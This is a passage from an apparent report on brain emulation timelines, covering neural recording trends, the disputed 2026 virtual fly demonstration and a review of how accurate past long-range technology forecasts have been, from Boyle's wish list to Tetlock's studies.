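Unlike wiring diagrams, which are made from dead tissue, recordings of neural activity require a living brain. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, the number would have grown from a few hundred in 2011 to about a thousand by 2025. Electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, and calcium imaging can record about a million in a mouse. Growth outpaced the trend mainly because optical methods overtook electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues now put the doubling time at roughly five years.

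If we extend that trend from a million neurons, researchers would record all 70 million in a mouse's brain around 2056 and all 86 billion in a human's around 2107. But that trend doesn't account for how often each neuron is measured. Neurons can fire many times a second, and most of the largest recordings are too slow to catch individual signals. Recording capacity, calculated as the number of neurons multiplied by the measurements per second, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling about every two and a half years. Schons estimates that today's best recordings measure a million neurons 20 times a second and thinks a complete recording needs 200 measurements a second. If capacity keeps growing at the same rate, researchers could make a complete recording of a mouse's brain around 2050 and a human's around 2075.

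The two measures give dates for humans about 30 years apart, and both dates may be meaningless. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can follow individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes reach deeper but damage tissue as they go in, so nobody could insert enough of them to cover a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think that a complete recording of a human brain at the level of single neurons will probably never be possible. Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that such a recording of a mouse brain may not happen until late this century, if at all. The exponential trend does not reflect the depth limit because researchers have so far recorded mostly from the layers that light can reach.

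Mapping has no comparable limit, because researchers can take as long as they need to image preserved tissue. They are therefore likely to have complete wiring diagrams of brains whose activity they can't fully record. To emulate such a brain, they would have to work out how each neuron behaves from its shape, its connections and the molecules it contains, which nobody can do reliably yet. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning how to do this in worms, flies and young fish, where researchers could eventually map and record the same animal. One group has already recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and imaged its brain, and Schons expected the connectome to be ready in 2026.

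### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems seemed to be well ahead of this plan. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly, which he called the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. According to Futurism, Wissner-Gross said that signals ran from the senses through the complete connectome to the body and back. Many people on social media concluded someone had uploaded a fly.

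Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes the demonstration as "still very much a work-in-progress" that builds directly on the published connectome and other groups' models. The virtual body, NeuroMechFly, was also an existing model from a Swiss laboratory.

The main dispute is about what made the body move. A fly's brain controls its legs through the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinates the muscles. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how Eon's brain model could have controlled a body when it seemed to have no nerve cord. Some other part of the software must have turned the brain model's output into steps, and that part could account for most of what looks lifelike. In Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, for example, a virtual fly walks and flies realistically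 without a brain model, controlled by a network trained on the movements of real flies.

*The digital sphinx* describes a deliberately absurd experiment. The researchers connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the layers in between to reproduce a walking fly's leg movements. Worms have no legs, so nothing in their wiring is for walking. If the combination can walk, walking is no evidence that a brain model is accurate. A reviewer of the paper wrote that its main purpose was to answer Eon's claims.

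Other independent assessments were sceptical too. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* found a lot of excitement and little evidence. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* criticised "science by press release" and called for agreed definitions and tests. A better test would examine the activity inside the model. Real flies have a ring of neurons in which a spot of activity moves round as the fly turns, like a compass needle. If this happened in an emulation without being programmed in, it would be much stronger evidence than a video of walking.

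Under one published definition, Eon's model comes close to being an emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a later edition of their report, set a minimum standard that includes an accurate connectome, several types of cell, and at least simple neurons that fire on a realistic timescale. The model must also cover at least 95 per cent of the brain's neurons, and 125,000 out of 140,000 is about 90 per cent. But the standard says nothing about accuracy, so a model could meet it and still behave quite unlike a fly. (Shiu, who led the work on the fly model, is one of the report's authors and owns shares in Eon, as the report discloses.)

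Eon also says it wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as the fly's, and a complete wiring diagram of one is unlikely to exist by then. An American programme to map mouse brains aims to image about one thirtieth of one by 2028. Eon could still meet its deadline by building a model with the right number of neurons but guessed connections, as the Fudan group did for the human brain.

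### Costs and dates after 2025

The table shows researchers' progress with each animal by 2025. The recordings are the largest that distinguish single neurons, and most are too slow to show each time a neuron fires.

| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded at once | Wiring diagram | What the best-known models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 50% | Complete, from about ten worms | Crawl towards a chemical |
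| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | 80% | Imaged, corrections under way | Respond to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1% | Complete | Reproduce feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2% | 0.2% of the brain, partly corrected | Reproduce responses in a patch of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Almost none | About a millionth of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Run at full size with estimated connections |

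The worm and the fly show that the amount of data doesn't simply depend on brain size. The fly's share is so low partly because air-filled tubes in its brain scatter light.

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, in three to eight years for around $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He describes his uncertainty as high, and says costs could easily be ten times greater and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. Even the latest of his dates for a human emulation, just before 2100, is well before 2125, the median date given by the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024.

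His estimates have changed a lot since 2023, when he first looked into the subject and found brain emulation absurd. He thought so partly because a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, mostly for human checking, and take up to 17 years. He now thinks it could be done in five years for about $100 million. He is relying on better software and two laboratory methods. One swells brain tissue to many times its size so that its connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and the other labels each neuron with its own combination of coloured proteins.

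Those methods work, but only on a small scale so far. The main demonstration of the coloured labels covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse's brain is some 50,000 times larger. Schons's budget of tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation is enough only if mapping becomes several times cheaper, because he estimates in the same essay that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. That is quite possible given how far costs have already fallen, but it is an extrapolation. His dates also assume that researchers will learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, an approach he calls speculative. Nobody has yet done this for a whole brain, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

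Schons doubts that AI will shorten these times as much as some readers might hope. Better software can trace neurons faster, but the work also includes dozens of steps with living animals and preserved tissue, and chemistry limits the speed of many of them. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people. It would behave like a human being but would not copy any particular person, so it would not be a whole brain emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, though it could still be a digital mind.

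## How accurate are technology forecasts ten to thirty years ahead?

Schons's dates for emulating mouse and human brains are roughly 10 to 25 years away. Researchers have checked how many old technology forecasts with similar horizons came true. The success rates they found range from 14 to 76 per cent, and much of the difference comes from what they counted as a success.

### From 14 to 76 per cent

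*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports two accuracy figures, the lower of which comes from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues. They looked at forecasts that gave a year for a technological event, and counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those 11 or more years ahead did.

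The window widens with the horizon, so it can't explain the drop, but the longer-range forecasts may have been about harder subjects. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so their 14 per cent figure applies to horizons of roughly 11 to 20 years.

The higher figure is Kott and Perconti's own. They collected 81 predictions, published between 1991 and 2000, about ground warfare technology in 2020 (a few were about 2025). The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an army study and a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the predictions from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A prediction scored 1 if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had a complete system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. No army had to adopt it. The average rating was 0.76.

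Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a robotic scout vehicle in 2020. If the vehicle appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the vehicle came too early. If it appeared in 2024, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a failure, and Fye and colleagues would count it as a success.

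Some predictions are very easy to get right if a technology that arrives early counts as a success. One statement on Kott and Perconti's list, made in 1996, is that a cruise missile will be stealthy. The US Air Force had been flying a stealthy cruise missile, the AGM-129, since the early 1990s, so the prediction as worded was already true. Other statements contradict each other. One source predicted laser weapons on combat aircraft and another predicted that there would be none, so no panel could have rated every statement fully accurate.

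Even for the same 81 predictions, the success rate depends on what counts as success. It is 73 per cent if a prediction must be rated above one half, 81 per cent if a rating of exactly one half also counts, and 89 per cent if a prediction only had to point towards research that was still active and had made significant progress.

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the scoring rule. In 1972, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was forecast to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The concentration was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was wrong if the deadline is applied strictly, but right under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, because five years is well within 30 per cent of a 28-year horizon. The forecast concentration for 2000 was only 3 per cent too high, but the forecast rise since 1972 was about 25 per cent too large.

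### The year 2000 as seen from 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". A 4 or 5 meant the prediction was wrong or absurd.

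Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. This rule is fairly strict, since a prediction rated 2 by six judges and 3 by the other two would average 2.25 and fail. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 per cent of the predictions passed. The best-rated predictions included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives in mining.

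Whether 45 per cent is a good score depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive, which would make them very overconfident. He also considers a milder reading, that they thought most of the innovations merely had a good chance of arriving.

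A second list in the book supports his harsher reading. It contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the 100 innovations on the first list must have had a probability above 83 per cent. They may not have chosen their words that carefully, but a success rate of 45 per cent is too low even for the milder reading.

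Kott and Perconti report that about 80 per cent of the predictions about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Similarly, military predictions about gathering and processing information had an average rating of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. This difference matters for brain emulation, which needs both better computers and better ways to slice, stain and image tissue.

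| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technological events | 11 to 20 | The event came within 30% of the horizon either side of the date | 14% |
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Eight judges gave an average rating of "good" or better | 45% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 scenarios in mental health care | 30 | The scenario happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
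| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20 to 30 | A tested, marketed or working system existed by 2020 | 76% (average rating) |

The 72 per cent in the table comes from only 18 yes-or-no predictions, 13 of which were correct. Someone who tossed a coin for each prediction would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

None of these rules suits the published dates for digital minds, because most are medians. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave median dates for many events, half of the events would come after their dates, so the forecaster would score only 50 per cent under a strict deadline. Readers usually want to know whether an event will happen at about the date given. The rule that Fye and colleagues used comes closest to testing this, and it produced by far the lowest score.

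### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people are bad at predicting the distant future. To test this, he commissioned the research group Arb to score old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their stories, not for being right. (This is less true of Clarke, who is also famous for proposing communications satellites in 1945.)

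Arb's researchers searched 475 essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. They rated each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The table gives the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead, as reported in Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The last column is recalculated from his counts.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the ambiguous ones | Success rate if they count as misses |
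|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, less so by Clarke, and thought Heinlein's record was bad. He called the three mediocre overall but far from hopeless. Leech (2022) similarly concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that they weren't great but weren't terrible.

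The software engineer Dan Luu found much lower accuracy in a different group. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as literally worded. Kurzweil, who had given himself 86 per cent, scored 7 per cent on a list of 59 predictions. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Most of the others had made predictions too vague, too few or too far ahead to score.

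Luu then looked for people who had done better. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. Luu concludes that good predictors know their subject in depth and study their own mistakes, whereas the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything.

Luu's comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion. He chose the successful predictors from memory, and he acknowledges that this could bias the result. Yegge was mostly writing about the next five to ten years, which are easier to predict than the next 30. Caplan mostly bet against other people's unlikely claims, and he was sometimes lucky. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month. Luu's percentages for futurists also come from only three people, and he graded their predictions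 himself.

But several of Luu's criticisms of Karnofsky are fair. Karnofsky left out near misses, which should count as misses. Arb also gave full marks to statements that could hardly have been wrong, such as Asimov's remark that computers "may well" foster human creativity. And Luu objects that most of the predictions were vague, so their success rate can't show how well people would do with precise ones.

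Most of the predictions in Arb's study had no clear date, so the researchers usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. A correct prediction may therefore show that a writer foresaw something but not that he knew when it would happen. The difficulty ratings are also questionable, because Clarke got 58 per cent of his difficult predictions right but only 47 per cent overall. Harder predictions should fail more often, so the raters may not have been able to judge how hard a prediction looked at the time.

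Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* provides a small check on Arb's work. Spicer gave an AI model one of Asimov's newspaper articles and asked it to find and score the predictions. The model found ten of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave seven of those the same score. Its other scores were generally harsher. The agreement is not fully independent, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's.

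If near misses count as misses, the science fiction writers score between 28 and 40 per cent, still several times higher than the scores Luu gave his futurists. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from Luu's stricter reading, since he would have thrown out or failed many statements that Arb marked right. The two groups also made different kinds of predictions. Kurzweil often said that a technology would be in wide use by a particular year, while many of Clarke's predictions were about what rockets and satellites would eventually be able to do.

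Karnofsky and Luu can therefore both be right about the people they studied. Thoughtful amateurs seem able to name some technologies that will matter in 30 or 50 years, though they also name a larger number that won't. Karnofsky's argument requires little more than that, because he claims only that a prediction about AI deserves attention if it has a substantial chance of being right. But his evidence gives little support to anyone's predicted dates, and the forecasters who gave dates did badly.

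Karnofsky also thinks that recent AI forecasts should be better than the ones Arb scored, because the forecasters spent thousands of hours on them, weighed counterarguments and stated probabilities. Luu replies that a probability is only as reliable as the knowledge it is based on. His example is an Open Philanthropy model of when AI might transform the world. The model's probability that this happens by 2100 ranges from 34 per cent if computing stops getting cheaper to 88 per cent if computing becomes free. The result therefore depends heavily on a long extrapolation of hardware prices, which Luu says was made by people without deep expertise in chips.

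### Why old forecasts teach so little

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead tend to be. He concluded that we can learn little about this from past forecasts, and gave seven reasons.

Many forecasts are too vague to judge right or wrong. For example, a 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The phrase could cover chess computers, programs that do well on IQ tests and nothing else, or only machines with human-like intelligence, and whether the forecast was right depends on which its author meant.

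Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000. When researchers looked for the actual number, they found two sources that disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Longer-range forecasts are harder to check because governments may stop collecting the relevant statistic before the forecast date.

Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. If Kahn and Wiener had given a probability for each innovation, there would be no dispute over what they meant by "probably agree."

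Muehlhauser's fourth reason is the lack of a baseline. Anyone can score well by predicting easy things, so a success rate means little unless we know how a simple method would have done on the same questions. Researchers could compare the forecasts with straight-line extrapolations, or with polls of educated people taken at the time, but hardly anyone collected such polls. For example, a poll in 1996 would have shown that informed people already knew about the stealthy cruise missile.

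Forecasters often had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check their answers. If one group did better than another, researchers usually can't tell whether it used a better method, knew more about the subject or had easier questions. Randomly assigning forecasters to methods would help, but the results would take at least ten years to arrive.

His last reason is that past forecasters may differ too much from present ones. Open Philanthropy's staff had practised calibration and knew about earlier research on forecasting, which should help them. But they wrote their forecasts quickly, often about events with no precedent.

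Open Philanthropy funded a new study modelled on the one by Fye and colleagues, but the new study had some of the same problems. It treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some odd verdicts. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

Every scoring study described so far checks the technologies that forecasters named and ignores the ones that nobody thought of. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work. An army that prepared for all 81 technologies on their list could still lose to a weapon that wasn't on it.

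### Questions with 25 years to run

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself. For the research behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts precise questions and had them give a probability for each possible answer. A typical question was whether a country's defence spending, as a share of its budget, would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten years. The forecasts covered periods of between one and 25 years. Because the possible answers were fixed in advance, he could compare the experts with random guessing.

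By 2005, only a few of Tetlock's ten-year questions had come due, and none of his 25-year ones had, so his "long-term" results mostly cover horizons of three to five years. These results are the source of the well-known claim that expert accuracy declines towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that accuracy did decline, but less than he had assumed.

Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, also gives a reason to doubt that accuracy always falls quickly. Its best forecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as they were four months before. This is compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, but it is weak evidence about forecasts 25 years ahead, because most of the tournament's forecasts covered only one to six months.

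In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published an analysis of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would move, two subjects where change is slow and rare. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts.

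Comparing specialists with generalists on the same questions gives a baseline of the kind Muehlhauser could not find in older studies. The baseline matters especially for rare events, because a forecaster who always predicts "no change" will usually be right. So the specialists' advantage on questions about nuclear weapons is evidence that knowledge can help with forecasts decades ahead.

A plausible reason for the difference is that building a nuclear bomb takes years and requires reactors or enrichment plants that experts can watch for, while borders can change within months of a political crisis. Human brain emulation would probably also give warning, since somebody would first have to map and record the brains of smaller animals. A conscious machine-learning system might not. But the study covers only two political subjects, so it can't show how well anyone would forecast either kind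 of digital mind.

### Testing a trend statistically

Trend-based forecasts are easier to test than opinions because researchers can generate them for past years, a method called hindcasting. A researcher picks an earlier year, fits a curve using only the data available up to then, and compares its forecasts with the later data. Repeating this for many years and technologies produces a large set of errors without waiting a decade. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for studies that extrapolate technological trends, and 25 of the nearly 5,500 search results met their criteria.

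In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting costs on data from 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles, did best. A generalised Moore's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially, so each doubling of total production takes about the same time.

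In 2016 Doyne Farmer and François Lafond went further and worked out how large the errors should be. They treated technological progress as a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's performance, such as the computing a dollar buys. Each year it changes by

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly improvement (the drift) and n(t) is a random shock that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. A good or bad year shifts all later values, because progress continues from wherever the technology now is and doesn't return to an old trend line.

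A forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends it τ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The future shocks are unknown, and τ of them add up to a variance of σ²τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/m. That mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. The total error variance is

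σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The two parts of the forecast error are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend's true rate.

Suppose σ is 0.2 a year, the forecaster has 20 years of data, and performance doubles every two years. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 100/20), or 0.6, so the standard deviation is about 0.77. Because y is a logarithm, that corresponds to a factor of e^0.77, or about 2.2. This is slightly more than one doubling, so the technology would typically reach a given level about two years earlier or later than forecast. The table gives the same calculation for longer horizons.

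| Years ahead | Typical error in performance | Typical error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Factor of 2.2 | 2 years |
| 20 | Factor of 3.5 | 4 years |
| 30 | Factor of 5.7 | 5 years |
| 50 | Factor of 14 | 8 years |
| 100 | Factor of 130 | 14 years |

"Typical" here means one standard deviation, so about a third of the errors would be larger. In Farmer and Lafond's full model, part of one year's shock also carries over into the next, which makes the errors larger. They tested this model on 53 technologies and found that it described the actual errors well.

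The dates in the table look surprisingly accurate because performance improves so fast. An error by a factor of 130 is about seven doublings, which take 14 years. On a slower trend, the same error in performance means a much larger error in the date. For example, the cost of mapping a neuron has halved about every five years. At that rate, mapping a whole human brain would become affordable around 2110. With the same σ and m as before, that date would typically be wrong by about 30 years, even if the trend never changed.

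### When the trend itself changes

The formula assumes that the drift stays constant. Small changes in drift do little harm because they look like ordinary noise, but a large one can make the calculated margin of error useless. For example, extending the growth in processor clock speeds between 1990 and 2000 gives about 9,500 GHz for 2024, when Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz. With σ at 0.2 and ten years of data, the typical error over 24 years should be a factor of about six, but the actual error was a factor of about 1,500. If the model were right, an error that large would occur only a few times in 100,000 forecasts.

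Changes in a trend matter more for longer forecasts, partly because there is more time for one to happen. If a trend has a 2 per cent chance of changing substantially each year, the chance of at least one such change is 18 per cent over ten years and 87 per cent over a hundred.

The effects of a change in the trend also have more time to build up over a longer forecast. Suppose performance doubles every two years for the next 20 years and every three years after that. A ten-year forecast would be unaffected. But a level of performance that the original trend would reach in 100 years would take 140. That 40-year delay is almost three times the typical error of 14 years in the table. If progress stopped after 20 years, technology would never reach that level of performance.

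More data on the same trend would do little to reduce this risk. With 100 years of data instead of 20, the typical error in forecasting a date a century ahead would fall from 14 years to about eight. The forecaster would know the past rate of progress very precisely but still not know whether it would continue.

Using the formula also requires knowing the level of performance needed, which is unknown for brain emulation. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's slower price trend, the levels of detail that most of their workshop's participants favoured give dates up to 45 years apart. That gap would remain even if the price of computing followed the trend exactly.

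Even a forecaster who knows what a trend depends on may get little warning before it changes. Luu recalls that undergraduate courses around 2000 already explained why processors would soon stop getting faster at the old rate, but clock speeds stalled only a few years later. That warning would have improved a forecast made in 2000 about the computers of 2010, but it came too late to help with one made in 1970.

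## What can be forecast a century or more ahead?

Astronomers can forecast an eclipse a century ahead to within minutes, because nothing that people discover or decide will affect it. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting technology. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023) wrote that he knew of nothing like a data set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead. In forecasting research, "long-range" usually means ten years or more. If Tetlock had also asked his experts in 1988 about the year 2088, nobody could score their answers for another 62 years. Growth models of world history can project that far ahead, but they have no scored record either.

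People made many individual predictions a century or more ago, but they seldom gave a probability and often gave no date.

### Boyle's wish list

In the 1660s the chemist Robert Boyle listed 24 things he hoped science could achieve, from "the Art of Flying" to "Varnishes perfumable by Rubbing". The Royal Society's *Robert Boyle's astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010), which announced the list's first public display, presents them as forecasts, but Felicity Henderson described them more accurately as hopes when the Society published a transcription two months later. According to The Appendix's *Perchance to Dream*, such wish lists were a genre that went back to Francis Bacon, who used them to set out especially desirable inventions. Boyle also believed that some of his items, such as glass that bends instead of breaking, had existed in the ancient world, and he hoped to recover them.

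If we treat the items as predictions anyway, about 14 have come true, including flight, working under water, and drugs that relieve pain or bring sleep. Three have partly come true: recovering some of the marks of youth, curing diseases "at a distance or at least by Transplantation", and building a ship that can sail in any wind and can't sink. The seven that have not come true include malleable glass, healing wounds at a distance, and a liquid that dissolves everything.

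Even a count of 14 is generous. Boyle wanted pendulums to keep time at sea, but the watch that solved the problem used a spring and a balance wheel. He also wanted people to need less sleep, but modern stimulants only postpone it. Other scorers are even more generous. Nautilus' *Has Science Realized This 350-Year-Old Alchemist Wish List?* (2015) counts a planned kilometre-high skyscraper towards "attaining gigantick dimensions", and *A wishlist of scientific breakthroughs by Robert Boyle* counts almost everything on the list as a success.

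The successes on Boyle's list came at very different times. John Harrison's sea watch took about a century, powered flight about 240 years and the first successful kidney transplant about 290. The list gives no hint of that order or those gaps. It also leaves out a calculating machine, although Blaise Pascal had built one in the 1640s.

### Richet's picture of 1992

The physiologist Charles Richet gave a date for his forecasts in *Dans cent ans* ("In a Hundred Years"), published in 1892. The critic Émile Faguet reviewed the book that year, in a piece included in *Propos littéraires* (1907). He describes Richet's method as extending the curves of the previous hundred years a little further across the blackboard. Where the facts were too thin or a chance event could change everything, Richet wrote that he didn't know.

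Faguet's summary contains about 17 predictions for 1992.

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Right (6) | Attempts at international arbitration; large parliamentary democracies with socialist institutions; big stores crushing small shops; mass schooling and cheap newspapers; machines doing most farm work while people leave the countryside; great progress in medicine |
| Mixed or hard to judge (4) | A republican Europe, except Russia and perhaps England; easy communication erasing national character; almost no religion; more madness |
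| Wrong (7) | War abolished or very rare; no more capitalists; nearly equal wealth; the end of the book by about 1990; 20 million people in London and seven million in Berlin; widespread alcoholism; suicide as the commonest way to die |

The prediction of "socialist institutions" was right only if the phrase covers welfare states. Most of Richet's correct predictions extended changes already well under way. For example, France had made primary schooling free and compulsory about ten years earlier. But extending a trend also produced the prediction about suicide, which had been rising in Europe for decades. In 1992 suicide accounted for only about 2 per cent of deaths in France, and London had about seven million people, not 20 million.

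Other population forecasts for specific dates were also wrong, some too low and some too high. According to Weird Historian's *Bold and Bleak Predictions from 1913 About the Future of Humanity*, the physician J. H. Kellogg extrapolated from falling marriage and birth rates that the last baby would be born in 2012. Von Foerster's 1960 equation gives an infinite population in 2026. H. G. Wells expected the New York area to have 40 million people a century after his forecast, and The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* gives the actual figure as 19 million.

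In 1900, the journalist John Elfreth Watkins forecast 350 to 500 million Americans within a hundred years. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Predictor Who Got It Right (Mostly)* puts the population in 2000 at 280 million, and notes that repeating the growth of the 19th century would have produced more than a billion. Watkins's forecast was too high, but closer than that extrapolation. He said he had consulted leading scientists, and whoever supplied the figure evidently expected growth to slow.

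### Bernal's mechanical bodies

The physicist J. D. Bernal made the prediction closest to a digital mind in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He imagined that when a person's body was worn out or fatally injured, surgeons would move the brain into a short, rigid cylinder, where machines would supply it with blood and connect its nerves to artificial eyes, ears and limbs. Later, people would connect their brains to one another. The resulting compound minds could live indefinitely by replacing members who died.

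Bernal went further and thought engineers could eventually replace brain cells with synthetic parts without breaking the continuity of consciousness. Chalmers based his silicon-chip argument on much the same replacement 66 years later. Bernal, however, asserted that consciousness would continue without arguing for it, and he asked readers to take his account "rather as a fable".

One of the six main developments in this part of the essay has happened, as surgeons now connect nerves to devices such as the cochlear implants that let some deaf people hear. A second, artificial life, has partly happened, since biologists have run living cells on genomes made in a laboratory. Nobody has kept a human brain alive in a machine, moved people into mechanical bodies, merged several minds or replaced brain cells with synthetic ones. He expected surgeons and biochemists to lead this work, and his account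 includes nothing like the electronic computer, on which both machine learning and brain emulation depend.

| Source | Predictions | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong or not yet | With a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyle, 1660s | 24 | 14 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Richet, 1892 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 17 |
| Bernal, 1929 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The totals are rough, since someone else could divide or grade these predictions differently. The last column matters more because Boyle and Bernal gave no dates, so they can't be wrong about timing and their failed predictions could still come true. Boyle's 14 successes therefore don't make him a better forecaster than Richet, who got only six right but named a year and so could be wrong about timing.

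### Which old predictions people remember

These three are not a random sample. Faguet names five other then-recent books about the future and calls the subject fashionable, but hardly anyone checks those books today. The Saturday Evening Post says that most people who make New Year predictions are soon forgotten, but that Watkins deserves to be remembered.

Preserving only the most successful forecasts can make past forecasters seem better than they were. Suppose 1,000 writers each publish 20 predictions, and each prediction independently has a 20 per cent chance of coming true. The average writer gets four right, but there is about a 93 per cent chance that at least one writer gets ten or more right by luck. If later generations reprint only that writer, readers will think that people in the past got at least half their predictions right.

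The bias can also run the other way, because ridiculous failures are as entertaining as brilliant successes, which is why people still retell Kellogg's prediction. Dull predictions that were roughly right or slightly wrong are probably forgotten most often. A fair estimate of the success rate would need all the predictions from some earlier year, including the forgotten ones.

### Is enough time enough?

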